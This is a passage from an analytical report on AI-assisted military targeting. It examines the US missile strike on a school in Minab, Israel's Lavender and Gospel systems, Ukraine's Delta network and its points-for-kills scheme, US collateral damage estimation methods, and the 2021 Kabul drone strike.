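The order of events is also uncertain. Just Security reports that after the first impact the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and that the second missile hit that room. The Associated Press and the monitoring group Airwars report that the calls began before any missile arrived. Both accounts could be true if the staff phoned twice. The interval between the missiles matters because a long enough gap might have given somebody time to reassess the target before the next one struck.

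There is much less doubt about who fired. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in March that neither Iran nor Israel has them.

The missile appears to have hit the building it was aimed at. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, which carries CNN's early report, describes a strike intended for the nearby Guard facility. In September a UN fact-finding mission, which accused the United States of a war crime, concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Both accounts can be true if the planners aimed at the school building because they thought it belonged to the Guard. In that case, more accurate weapons would not have prevented the strike on the school.

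By then the only check left was the unit's own before launch. The sailors who fire a Tomahawk work from coordinates, usually hundreds of kilometres away, and cannot see the building. They could confirm that they had the right coordinates, and they did.

### How many people died

| Source | Deaths | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, 28 February | At least 108 | A count of bodies, which they thought too low |
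| Iranian state media | About 150, then 168 | The later figure became Iran's official symbol of the attack |
| NPR, and Just Security | At least 165 | Early press figures |
| The Intercept | At least 175 | Early press figure |
| CNN | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults, attributed to state media |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 of them schoolchildren |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 identified by name: 123 children and 34 adults |

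NPR's figure comes from OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), and the next figure comes from The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). CNN's breakdown is in Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The highest total may count the adults twice, because it adds 14 adults to 168 children, while the Associated Press reports Iran's 168 as the number of all the dead.

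*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) lists the prosecutor's figures: 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. These add up to 155, one short of the prosecutor's total of 156.

Airwars has the best count because it spent months matching names to people. All the children it identified were 13 or younger. The adults included 26 staff and five parents, each of whom lost at least one child. Airwars also estimates that 95 to 111 people were injured.

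### The official response

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that US forces had hit the school. An official who spoke to the Associated Press was more cautious, saying the military knew immediately that it had struck nearby but needed time to verify Iran's claim about a school.

On 7 March President Trump told reporters that Iran had struck the school. The next day, according to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Within days the press learned that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in which investigators were to interview everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike.

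The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. CNN's sources said the command then restricted the interview material to a handful of officers, although commanders still striking Iran could have learned from it. The Pentagon also delayed the usual third phase of battle damage assessment. A US official defended the delay, saying the failures went back years and needed more examination. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, Central Command's head, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. A month later Trump said, "I don't think it was us."

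On 13 July, lawmakers publicly demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon admitted its mistake and gave details in less than a month.

### People or software

People suspected AI almost immediately, because the press had just reported that US forces were using Claude and Maven. On 18 March, Semafor reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human error. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and overlooked public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. Semafor thought AI was unlikely to make such an error, and noted that an internet search could have prevented the disaster. Officials also told The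 New York Times (2026) that new technology was probably not the cause.

This is convincing about the origin of the error. The DIA's entry went out of date before the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, and the naval base was not a chatbot's invention. Semafor's sources are weaker evidence of what happened in February 2026. They spoke less than three weeks after the strike, but they described what staff would normally have done before one and could not say whether anyone had asked for the extra image check.

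Bloomberg's sources, who had been involved in the internal review and spoke six months later, agreed that the intelligence was bad and the satellite imagery out of date. They also said that some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven. Some users expected the software to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though nobody seems to know why.

Palantir's own marketing may be one reason some staff expected a warning about old intelligence. An undated Palantir product sheet for Target Workbench, its target-management software, advertises alerts that flag "the decay time of intelligence" and says that users can connect the software to a no-strike list. A user who knew of these claims could reasonably have assumed that no alert meant the data was current. The sheet does not show which alerts Central Command had switched on. If CNN is right that such warnings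 did arrive, superiors bypassed a warning while some of their staff were still waiting for one.

The company replied to Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data entered into Maven. The company's reply is fair about who maintains the DIA's records, but it doesn't settle whether a system that recommends a target for the first day of a war should show its users how old the evidence is.

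After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. By November the company was promoting its focus on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The new functions support Semafor's point that software can catch such errors, but they also show that Palantir could improve the checking once it had a reason to. No public figures show how many errors the functions catch or how often they raise false alarms.

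Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says AI is not picking the targets. In a CBS interview reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), he said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If the 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, they spent 4,000 hours, or four hours per strike. The one person spends about 14 seconds per strike. Much of the old time must have gone on matching aircraft to bombs, so losing that time need not put a school at greater risk. But a planner with 14 seconds per strike will not open a recent photograph of the site, as one with four hours might.

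The two explanations are therefore compatible. People let the record go out of date, and the software then helped other people act on it faster than they could check it. The dispute is whether a slower process would have saved the school. Staff had reviewed the building several times at the old pace without noticing that the record was out of date, which counts against blaming Maven. But those reviewers were not preparing a strike, so they may have had less reason to check carefully. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the job. He blames these problems more than the pace or the software.

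### What the Pentagon has not published

O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November 2026. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months.

Without it, outsiders cannot tell who approved the Minab entry, when the record was marked as last reviewed, or whether anyone requested vetting. It is also unclear whether the warnings about old data appeared beside this target or applied only to the list in general. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site, and the Pentagon has not answered publicly. Early in the inquiry, even the investigators did "not yet fully understand" how the bad information had passed from the DIA to Central Command, according to Gizmodo. The software's logs might show how long someone had the entry open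 before accepting it, if the system records this and Central Command has kept the logs.

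## How Israel and Ukraine have built their targeting systems

The record that led US forces to the Minab school described a building. In Gaza, the Israeli army's software reportedly listed people as well as buildings, while Ukraine's software marks soldiers and equipment that a drone has just filmed. Outsiders have trouble judging either system because much of the public information about the Israeli tools comes from anonymous officers whom the army contradicts, and most figures on Ukraine's software come from its government, which is proud of the software and trades access to its data with allies.

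### Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy

Two days into the war in Gaza, Israel's top general, Herzi Halevi, told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army hadn't approved that many. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, takes this exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, in a strip of land some 40 km long. US forces later averaged about 300 a day against the whole of Iran.

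Three tools reportedly helped the army find targets this fast, one of which, Lavender, dealt with people. For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with it or similar software during the war. They said it marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, and had marked as many as 37,000 people. Ben Daniel describes the output as scores on a list. As with SKYNET, a lower cut-off would give a longer list with more mistakes.

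The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings and other facilities that militants might be using. According to reports that The Conversation summarised, it generated targets "almost automatically". A headline on the same site put its output at 100 targets a day. At that rate it would have supplied 3,500 in 35 days, less than a quarter of the total, so the army must have found most of its targets some other way.

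"Where's Daddy?" tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when one of them came home. Officers told Abraham that home was the easiest place to find a man. The army usually bombed the home at night, when his whole family was there.

Abraham reports that in the first weeks of the war, officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one person working eight-hour shifts could get through all 37,000 names in 26 days. By comparison, the American task force in Yemen and Somalia had taken a median of 4.8 years to develop a single target.

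The officers knew that the software made errors in roughly 10 per cent of cases. If that means one in ten of the people it marked, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had only a loose connection to a militant group or none at all. The 10 per cent would then be a share of the people flagged, unlike SKYNET's false-alarm rate. The figure also depends on what the army counted as an error, and a stricter definition of a militant would raise it. The 20-second check would have removed few of these people, because it could catch a woman on the list but not a wrongly marked man.

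Officers also described limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. Two sources said the army had let them kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant, usually with unguided bombs, according to The Washington Times (2024), citing the Guardian. The army authorised as many as 100 for a Hamas commander, according to Nordot. If the army had struck all 37,000 people on the list and killed 15 civilians each time, 555,000 civilians would have died, about a quarter of Gaza's population. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths in the war by February 2026, so the army can't have struck everyone on the list and used the full allowance each time.

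### The army's denials

The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said it used no AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to verify every target independently, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

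Parts of the army's response could be true even if the officers' accounts are accurate. The army said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack, which would be technically correct even if officers took only 20 seconds to confirm a name. The army could also have a directive to verify targets that hurried officers ignored, although Abraham reports that the army itself gave them sweeping approval to use the lists.

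The army's denial that it has any predictive software is harder to accept. In April 2024 the Guardian reported on a video of a talk at Tel Aviv University about a year earlier, in which an Israeli colonel discussed using data science to locate terrorists. The talk fits poorly with the denial, though it came before the war and so can't show how the army used Lavender in Gaza.

An army spokesman also posted two denials, which The Washington Times quotes. He said that the army had not "automatically approved" any attack on a Hamas member that was expected to kill 15 to 20 civilians. An attack that an officer approves after 20 seconds isn't automatic, so this doesn't rule out the limit the officers described. He also said that the army had never targeted a Hamas member when it expected 100 civilian deaths. This contradicts the officers' account, so either he or they must be wrong.

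Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) noted that the Israeli army does not seem to dispute that it used technology to produce targets on a large scale. Outsiders can't fully test the other claims unless the army gives them access to its systems, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* by RUSI, a British defence institute. RUSI still thought the evidence suggested that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

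### What the NAZA film added

The largest new body of testimony is a documentary that opened in Venice in September 2026. Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers for it, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the army's Hebrew shorthand for collateral damage. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, the army gave each potential strike a NAZA number, the number of civilian deaths it would accept, counting a baby and an adult as one each. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, translates the term as expected casualties. The soldiers seem to have used the word both for a forecast of casualties, which US planners also make, and for a limit on them.

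Officers in the film said the software used data from thousands of hacked mobile phones, and that the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone were enough to trigger an airstrike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*. Abraham told Reuters that the number for a strike could sometimes reach 500, five times the highest figure from 2024.

Abraham and Szor also write that in many cases the target was not in the house. The estimate of 3,700 counts only people whom Lavender wrongly marked. The 10 per cent error rate also excludes strikes that kill a correctly marked man's family or neighbours after he has gone out again.

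The film confirms the 2024 article less strongly than its 24 witnesses would suggest, because the article's six officers may be among them. Abraham wrote the article and co-directed the film, and some of the film's testimony had already appeared in his articles. In *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, Zlochin (2026) doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. He says the system is designed to minimise casualties and that the film misrepresents it. He is right that a careful army estimates civilian deaths before a strike. But whether the estimate protects anyone depends on how many deaths the army allows, and a limit of 20 civilians for one junior fighter would be very loose.

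Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, called the film an attack on the state and said the army would examine legal action against those involved. In mid-September the army had not decided whether to investigate, because its officials hadn't seen the film. In January 2026, Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted that around 70,000 people had died in Gaza, after routinely disputing such figures. The figure is evidence of the scale of the killing but not of how the software worked. The researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who have analysed Lavender from the published accounts, argue in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, that the harm comes from Lavender's design.

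### How a sighting becomes a strike in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta system began with volunteers who flew reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces in 2014. Their sightings reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone. The volunteers built a shared digital map to replace the calls. The army preferred paper maps and largely resisted the digital one for years, until the Russian invasion of 2022. By August 2025 it had introduced Delta at every level. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* contrasts this bottom-up history with the Pentagon's centrally managed effort to connect its own forces. The US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta joins every drone, sensor and weapon in one network and that the American system does not.

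The map in Ukraine's DELTA system combines drone video, radio intercepts, satellite images and reports from soldiers. Troops add more than 8 million objects to it every month, and it carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. Image-recognition software called Avengers searches the video for Russian equipment. In September 2024 it was finding up to 12,000 items a week, according to CEPA, a Washington research institute. Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1323* later reported that a detection took 2.2 seconds.

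People still do most of the watching. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that Avengers analyses more than 100,000 streams a month. If Averre and the ministry count streams the same way, that is less than 5 per cent of the video Delta carries.

In *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, Méheut and Konovalova (2026) describe a strike they watched from an underground command post on the eastern front. Frames on the screens marked Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, and anything hard to identify in orange. A red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, which put a diamond on a map visible to every nearby unit. Within minutes, three attack drones were closing in. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from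 two other units.

The diamond stays on the map with a record of the target's history. When an officer clicked on one that marked a Russian howitzer, a tab showed when it was first sighted, which Ukrainian units had attacked it and how often. With this record, the next crew can avoid wasting a drone on a wreck or repeating a tactic that failed.

A battalion chief of staff said that the time between a target's position being reported and the first artillery rounds being fired had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. The officer was describing artillery, though NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applies the figure to drones.

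In the strike that Méheut and Konovalova describe, the people who decided to attack watched live video and didn't ask a higher headquarters for permission. When one crew failed, another could take over. But nobody outside the fight checked the target first. A shared marker can also spread a mistake, because three units may attack the same wrong target based on one officer's entry. None of the colours the reporters list is for civilians. That may be tolerable along a front line that most civilians have left, but some still live nearby, and the same design would be much more dangerous in a city.

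### Points for verified hits

After a strike, troops upload the video to Delta, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence-technology programme, check it. Each verified result earns the unit points to spend on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in Brave1's online market. Petrov gives some of the values in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*: 12 points for a casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one, so four casualties earn more than a destroyed tank.

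The ministry changes the point values to direct units towards the targets it wants hit, though local commanders still choose what to attack. It doubled the points for personnel in September 2025, when Russia was attacking with small groups of infantry, and in April 2026 it made a drone operator worth twice as many points as an infantryman. On 4 December it began offering air-defence units five times the usual points for shooting down jet-powered attack drones, according to Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*.

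About 95 per cent of Ukraine's drone units take part in its "points-for-kills" procurement system, which supplements normal state supply, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*. By November 2026 the system had delivered more than 774,000 items.

| Period | Drone hits recorded |
|---|---|
| All of 2025 | nearly 820,000 |
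| January 2026 | 105,798 |
| June 2026 | 200,218 |
| October 2026 | 257,264 |
| 2026 up to 19 November | more than 2 million |

The figure for 2025 comes from the office of the President of Ukraine, and the others come from the defence ministry. A hit means that a drone struck its target, whether or not the target was destroyed, so one vehicle can presumably account for several hits. Averre finds the total credible because the troops have video of every strike. The video makes the count much more reliable than an ordinary claim of enemy losses, but the people who check it work for the government that publishes the count.

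October's total works out to 8,300 hits a day. If each video takes two minutes to review, 35 people working eight-hour shifts could check them all.

The scheme also gives units a reason to attack whatever scores well, even if a target worth fewer points matters more to the battle. The ministry adds to this pressure by publishing rankings of units by points. Video makes it difficult to invent a hit, and changing the point values can correct some of the bad incentives. But the values that Petrov and Laichter give include no deduction for killing a civilian, and neither describes reviewers checking whether a target was lawful.

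### The choices that affect human judgement

| | Israel in Gaza, according to the officers | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Phone data and other intelligence on residents | Drone video, intercepts, satellite images, soldiers' reports |
| What the software proposes | People, buildings, and the moment a man is home | Objects and soldiers visible in the video |
| Who approves | Intelligence officers, within limits from above | The unit's own command post |
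| How fast | About 20 seconds to review a name | Three to five minutes from report to artillery fire |
| How results are checked | Investigation of "exceptional incidents", in the army's words | Video of each claimed hit |

The two times are not directly comparable because the Ukrainian one covers the whole sequence. In 20 seconds, a person can look at an image and check whether software has correctly marked a howitzer. An officer cannot confirm that a man belongs to Hamas that way, and would have to read phone records and other intelligence. Reviewers therefore need much more time to check software that scores people than software that spots equipment, and according to the officers, the Israeli reviewers had very little.

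Ukraine's system is also used to target people. Almost 240,000 of the 820,000 results that Delta collected over a year, or 29 per cent, concerned enemy personnel. But a crew attacking a soldier at the front needs to establish only that he is an enemy soldier, which video can often show, and not his name or where he lives.

In Gaza, officers approved individual targets, but the general permission to adopt Lavender's lists came from above, and that one decision weakened the check on up to 37,000 names. In Ukraine, a careless duty officer endangers only the people at the location he marks. Central approval can be stricter than it was in Gaza, as it was for strikes in Yemen and Somalia, but relaxing a central rule affects every strike.

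Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. His opening story partly undercuts this claim, since Netanyahu told Halevi that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down, which the air force could have done without a target list. Ben Daniel makes a stronger, narrower point that software that produces targets by the thousand lets an army bomb at that rate while an officer still signs for each strike, so an outsider can learn very little from the signature.

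An army that reviews the result of every strike can learn how often its information was wrong. Ukraine's reviewers could record this if the ministry asked them to check more than whether a strike hit. If the Israeli army reviewed each strike on a home, it would know how often the targeted man was inside, but it has published no such figure.

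## How a single strike is checked and approved

The Israeli officers who spent 20 seconds on each name were doing a very short version of what the US military calls positive identification. Once a target is on a list or a drone has found it, several other decisions remain. Under US doctrine, different people make them, and each sees only part of the evidence.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they work from |
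|---|---|---|
| Is this the right target? | Intelligence staff, then the strike team just before the attack | The target folder, then live video and intercepts |
| How many civilians might be hurt? | A trained collateral damage analyst | Satellite images, population figures, tables of weapon effects |
| Which weapon, and when? | A weapons specialist, working with the analyst | The target's construction and the effect the commander wants |
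| Is it lawful? | A military lawyer, who advises | The folder, the estimate and the rules of engagement |
| Should it go ahead? | A commander of the rank the rules require | A summary, the lawyer's advice, sometimes live video |
| Should it stop? | The commander, or the crew | Whatever is visible in the last minutes |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on forecasting civilian harm, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), requires staff to identify a target twice, once while they develop it and again before the attack. If they can't identify it, the process stops. The collateral damage analyst must confirm that somebody has identified the target but doesn't repeat the work, even though a footnote in the manual attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets.

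The lawyer checks whether the strike complies with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and whether this commander has the authority to approve it. A lawyer who understands how analysts estimate collateral damage can question their estimate. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing with "General Counsel" on its title slide, covers the estimation method alongside the law of war directives. But lawyers rarely have a source of facts beyond the target folder.

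Crews can refuse to fire. In Afghanistan around 2010, a pilot supporting ground troops normally needed the ground commander's direction to release a weapon, but could always decide not to, as McNeal explains in *Guest Post*. Air Force leaders told pilots they would support a refusal even if it contravened the ground commander's orders. That protects a pilot who doubts a target, but he may have no reason to doubt it if he has only the video and what the strike team has told him.

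### The five levels of a collateral damage estimate

The American method is essentially five questions. Has somebody identified the target? Are there civilians or protected places within the weapon's reach? Could a different weapon, or another way of using it, spare them? If not, how many civilian casualties are likely? Would that harm be excessive, or does a higher commander have to decide? The method also covers armed drones. In a letter that Manes (2010) filed in court, a Pentagon lawyer wrote that the military generally treats weapons fired from drones like those fired from other aircraft.

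The analyst marks a hazard area around the target and looks for civilian buildings and people inside it. If there are none, the collateral damage estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. If there are some, the analyst moves to the next level, which assumes a more restricted attack and usually gives a smaller hazard area.

In this invented case, a militia keeps weapons in a shed 300 metres from a farmhouse and 60 metres from a block of flats. The distances in the table are also invented and don't describe any real weapon.

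| Level | What the analyst assumes | Hazard distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon | 1,000 m | High: both buildings are inside |
| 2 | A guided weapon, type not yet chosen | 500 m | High: both are inside |
| 3 | One particular weapon | 200 m | High: the flats are inside |
| 4 | The same weapon, with the ground or the shed absorbing part of the effect | 80 m | High: part of the flats is inside |
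| 5 | The same attack, with a forecast of casualties | 80 m | Depends on the number of people |

At level 5, the analyst estimates how many people are in the affected part of the flats, using population tables or better local intelligence. Suppose there are 40 at night and 8 by day. Only the outer half of the hazard area touches the building, and the method counts a quarter of the people indoors there as casualties. The forecast is 10 casualties at night and 2 by day.

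The commander then compares the forecast with a casualty threshold, which the military called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the threshold is 5, the local commander can approve a daytime strike but must send a night strike to a higher authority. McNeal reports that the real threshold in Iraq around 2005 was 30, meaning that a planned strike needed approval from the defence secretary or above if staff expected 30 or more civilian casualties. In Afghanistan around 2010, the threshold was one. Commanders in the field could have approved the invented strike at any hour under the Iraq rule, but under the Afghanistan rule it would have needed the higher approval even by day.

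The threshold determined who had to decide on a strike. A strike below it could still be unlawful, since five deaths can be excessive if the target is trivial. But a busy staff might easily treat the number as an allowance. The Pentagon removed these thresholds from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily, and counted the removal among the lessons of the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. It keeps the current version of the method secret, so outsiders can't tell exactly which strikes now need higher-level approval. Analysts still learn to forecast casualties. An August 2026 course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists a casualty estimation worksheet among the training materials.

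### What the estimate leaves out

A strike with a "low" estimate can still carry some risk. At the first three levels, the edge of the hazard area is where an unprotected person standing in the open has just under a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. If ten people stood just outside that edge, the expected number of serious injuries could in principle be nearly one, and the strike could still be rated "low". The tables round distances up, so the real risk is probably smaller.

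The 2015 manual also lists harm that the method doesn't count:

- People whose arrival nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing cars. If a bus with 20 passengers stopped beside the invented shed, the daytime forecast would still be 2.
- Weapons that malfunction or go astray in ways nobody expected.
- Secondary explosions, for instance when a bomb sets off stored ammunition.

A mistake about the target itself can leave far more people out of the forecast. If a building has both military and civilian uses, the analyst goes to level 5 and counts everyone in the affected part as a civilian unless there is better intelligence. If the folder lists the building as purely military, the forecast covers the neighbours but not the people inside.

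Recent images are one defence against this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) limited their age to 90 days, or 180 if nothing suggested that the area had changed. The 2015 edition allowed older images, but analysts had to tell the commander about the added risk if they couldn't base the estimate on images less than 90 days old. By that standard, staff would have had to give a warning about the seven-year-old images they reportedly used for Minab.

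McNeal's figures on past strikes suggest that the method is reliable for the part of the risk it calculates. Among planned US Central Command operations that followed the method, fewer than 1 per cent caused civilian casualties. Staff had failed to identify the target properly in 70 per cent of those cases, and weapons had malfunctioned in 22 per cent. A commander had knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate in only 8 per cent.

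These figures leave out emergency air support for troops under fire, and they depend on the military finding out whom it killed. But 92 per cent of the known cases had causes that the casualty forecast doesn't cover, so a more accurate forecast would have prevented few of them. It could still help in other ways. Defense Daily reported an argument for checking forecasts against actual casualties, because a model that is too pessimistic restricts commanders needlessly and one that is too optimistic understates the deaths.

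### When there is little time

In dynamic targeting, a controller with the troops, a forward observer or an aircrew may make a field estimate, usually verbally. The 2015 manual calls this a degraded mode that can increase the risk. It says the approval chain should include a certified analyst and staff should record the estimate for later review. Level 4, which depends on details such as how nearby buildings are constructed, is normally not allowed, so the people making the estimate have less information and fewer ways to reduce the harm.

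A moving car that is clear of houses when the commander approves the strike may be beside one when the missile lands, so the manual tells analysts to allow for the missile's flight time and the target's speed. It also calls estimates "perishable", so an old one is no use if people have since moved into the area.

Forces acting in self-defence can skip more of the process. The manual states that the method does not limit a commander's right to defend his forces, and that it should not be the sole reason to delay firing on a lawful target. Troops under attack can't wait for someone to consult a population table. But US forces also apply self-defence rules to attacks they believe are about to happen. In those cases, the justification for skipping steps depends on the same intelligence that those steps would have tested.

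### Kabul, 29 August 2021

People watched Zemari Ahmadi on live video for eight hours and then killed him and nine members of his family. Nobody has reported that software proposed him as a target.

US forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport. Three days before the drone strike, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at one of the airport's gates. In the 36 hours before the strike, US leaders at the airport received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, some of it conflicting. One recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. Corollas are extremely common in Kabul, so this detail alone could not identify the attackers. The strike cell, the team running the drones, sent up to six Reapers to watch a compound that it believed ISIS-K planners were using.

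General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed Central Command, gave the timeline at a briefing that U.S. Central Command (2021) transcribed.

| Local time | What the drones showed | How the strike cell read it |
|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | A white Corolla stops at the compound and its occupants collect a bag | It matches both the tip and the place |
| 11:19 | Three men unload bags and jugs at another compound | At about this time, a report arrives that an ISIS-K leader is dropping off supplies |
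| 14:00–15:47 | Men load the boot | They are loading explosives |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard 3 km from the airport, and a man approaches it | It is closer to the airport than at any time that day, and he is a co-conspirator |
| 16:53 | A missile hits the car | The fireball shows that there were explosives on board |

Ahmadi worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. The military learned only afterwards that the compound where he unloaded the jugs was the group's office. The New York Times found that the containers in the boot held water and that the last courtyard was his home. According to Central Command documents that the Times obtained and Truthout quoted, military analysts had thought a package contained explosives because the men handled it carefully, and that his winding route was an attempt to avoid surveillance.

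The strike cell could have watched for longer without learning much more. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a one in ten chance at 09:00 that the car belonged to a bomber. If a bomber and an aid worker are equally likely to load heavy containers into a car, seeing it happen leaves the chance at one in ten, and so do ten more sightings like it. Finding out whose office the men had entered would have been far more useful than another hour of video.

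As precautions, the strike cell waited until the car had stopped and used a single missile set to explode inside it. But the cell had only two minutes between the car's arrival and the strike to see who was in the courtyard, and it reported two men. According to CBS News, video from two minutes before the launch showed a child, whom nobody noticed at the time. The Center for Civilians in Conflict lists the dead: Ahmadi, his sons Zamir (20), Faisal (16) and Farzad (10), his cousin Naser (30), and five children aged between two and seven.

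Those children were at a family home, so they weren't unpredictable passers-by, whom the collateral damage method leaves out. If the house lay within the hazard area, a full level 5 estimate would have assigned it an average number of residents whether or not the cameras showed any. It isn't public whether anyone made one.

The strike cell's commander, who was in Kabul, had the authority to fire, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. McKenzie said the strike followed self-defence rules and that the team had reached "reasonable certainty". He said it was "not a rushed strike", but also that there had been no time to build a pattern of life. Both statements are partly true, because the team had all day to follow the car but didn't know the driver's routine and felt it had to act before he could reach the airport.

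In the first official announcement, U.S. Central Command (2021) cited "significant secondary explosions" as a sign that the car had carried explosives. Investigators later thought a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause. Documents that Truthout quoted show that analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and concluded within three hours that at least three children were dead. McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September.

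### What the official review decided

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike independently. His team interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who were directly involved, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Said found the initial interest in the car reasonable given the available intelligence. The failure therefore came in the hours afterwards, when the strike team should have been testing its suspicion.

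He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. He described "an aggregate process breakdown" involving many people (Roll Call, 2021, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*) and left any lesser discipline to the commanders. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then asked two generals for recommendations, including McKenzie, who had publicly accepted full responsibility for the strike. Neither general recommended punishing anyone, and Austin didn't call for it himself. On 13 December the Pentagon announced that it would discipline nobody (Martinez, 2021, *No punishments for deadly US drone strike in Kabul*).

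The finding of honest error is plausible, because nobody has shown that the team knew who Ahmadi was or that there were children in the courtyard. Outsiders can't check much of the rest because the Pentagon classified the full report and published only a one-page summary, which Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* criticised. According to The Intercept (2021), the case showed that the evidence behind a fatal strike is often "razor thin". The Times later sued and obtained 66 redacted pages of Central Command's earlier investigation, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

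Said recommended better sharing of information during a strike, a review of how teams check for civilians, and measures against confirmation bias. He suggested a "red team", people who sit with the strike cell and argue against its conclusions. On 29 August, someone in that role might have asked what an innocent driver would have done differently. According to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Press Secretary John F. Kirby Holds a Press Briefing*, Austin approved the generals' changes to procedure, but most are classified, so it isn't publicly known whether strike cells now have anyone in that role.

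## How well people check what the software recommends

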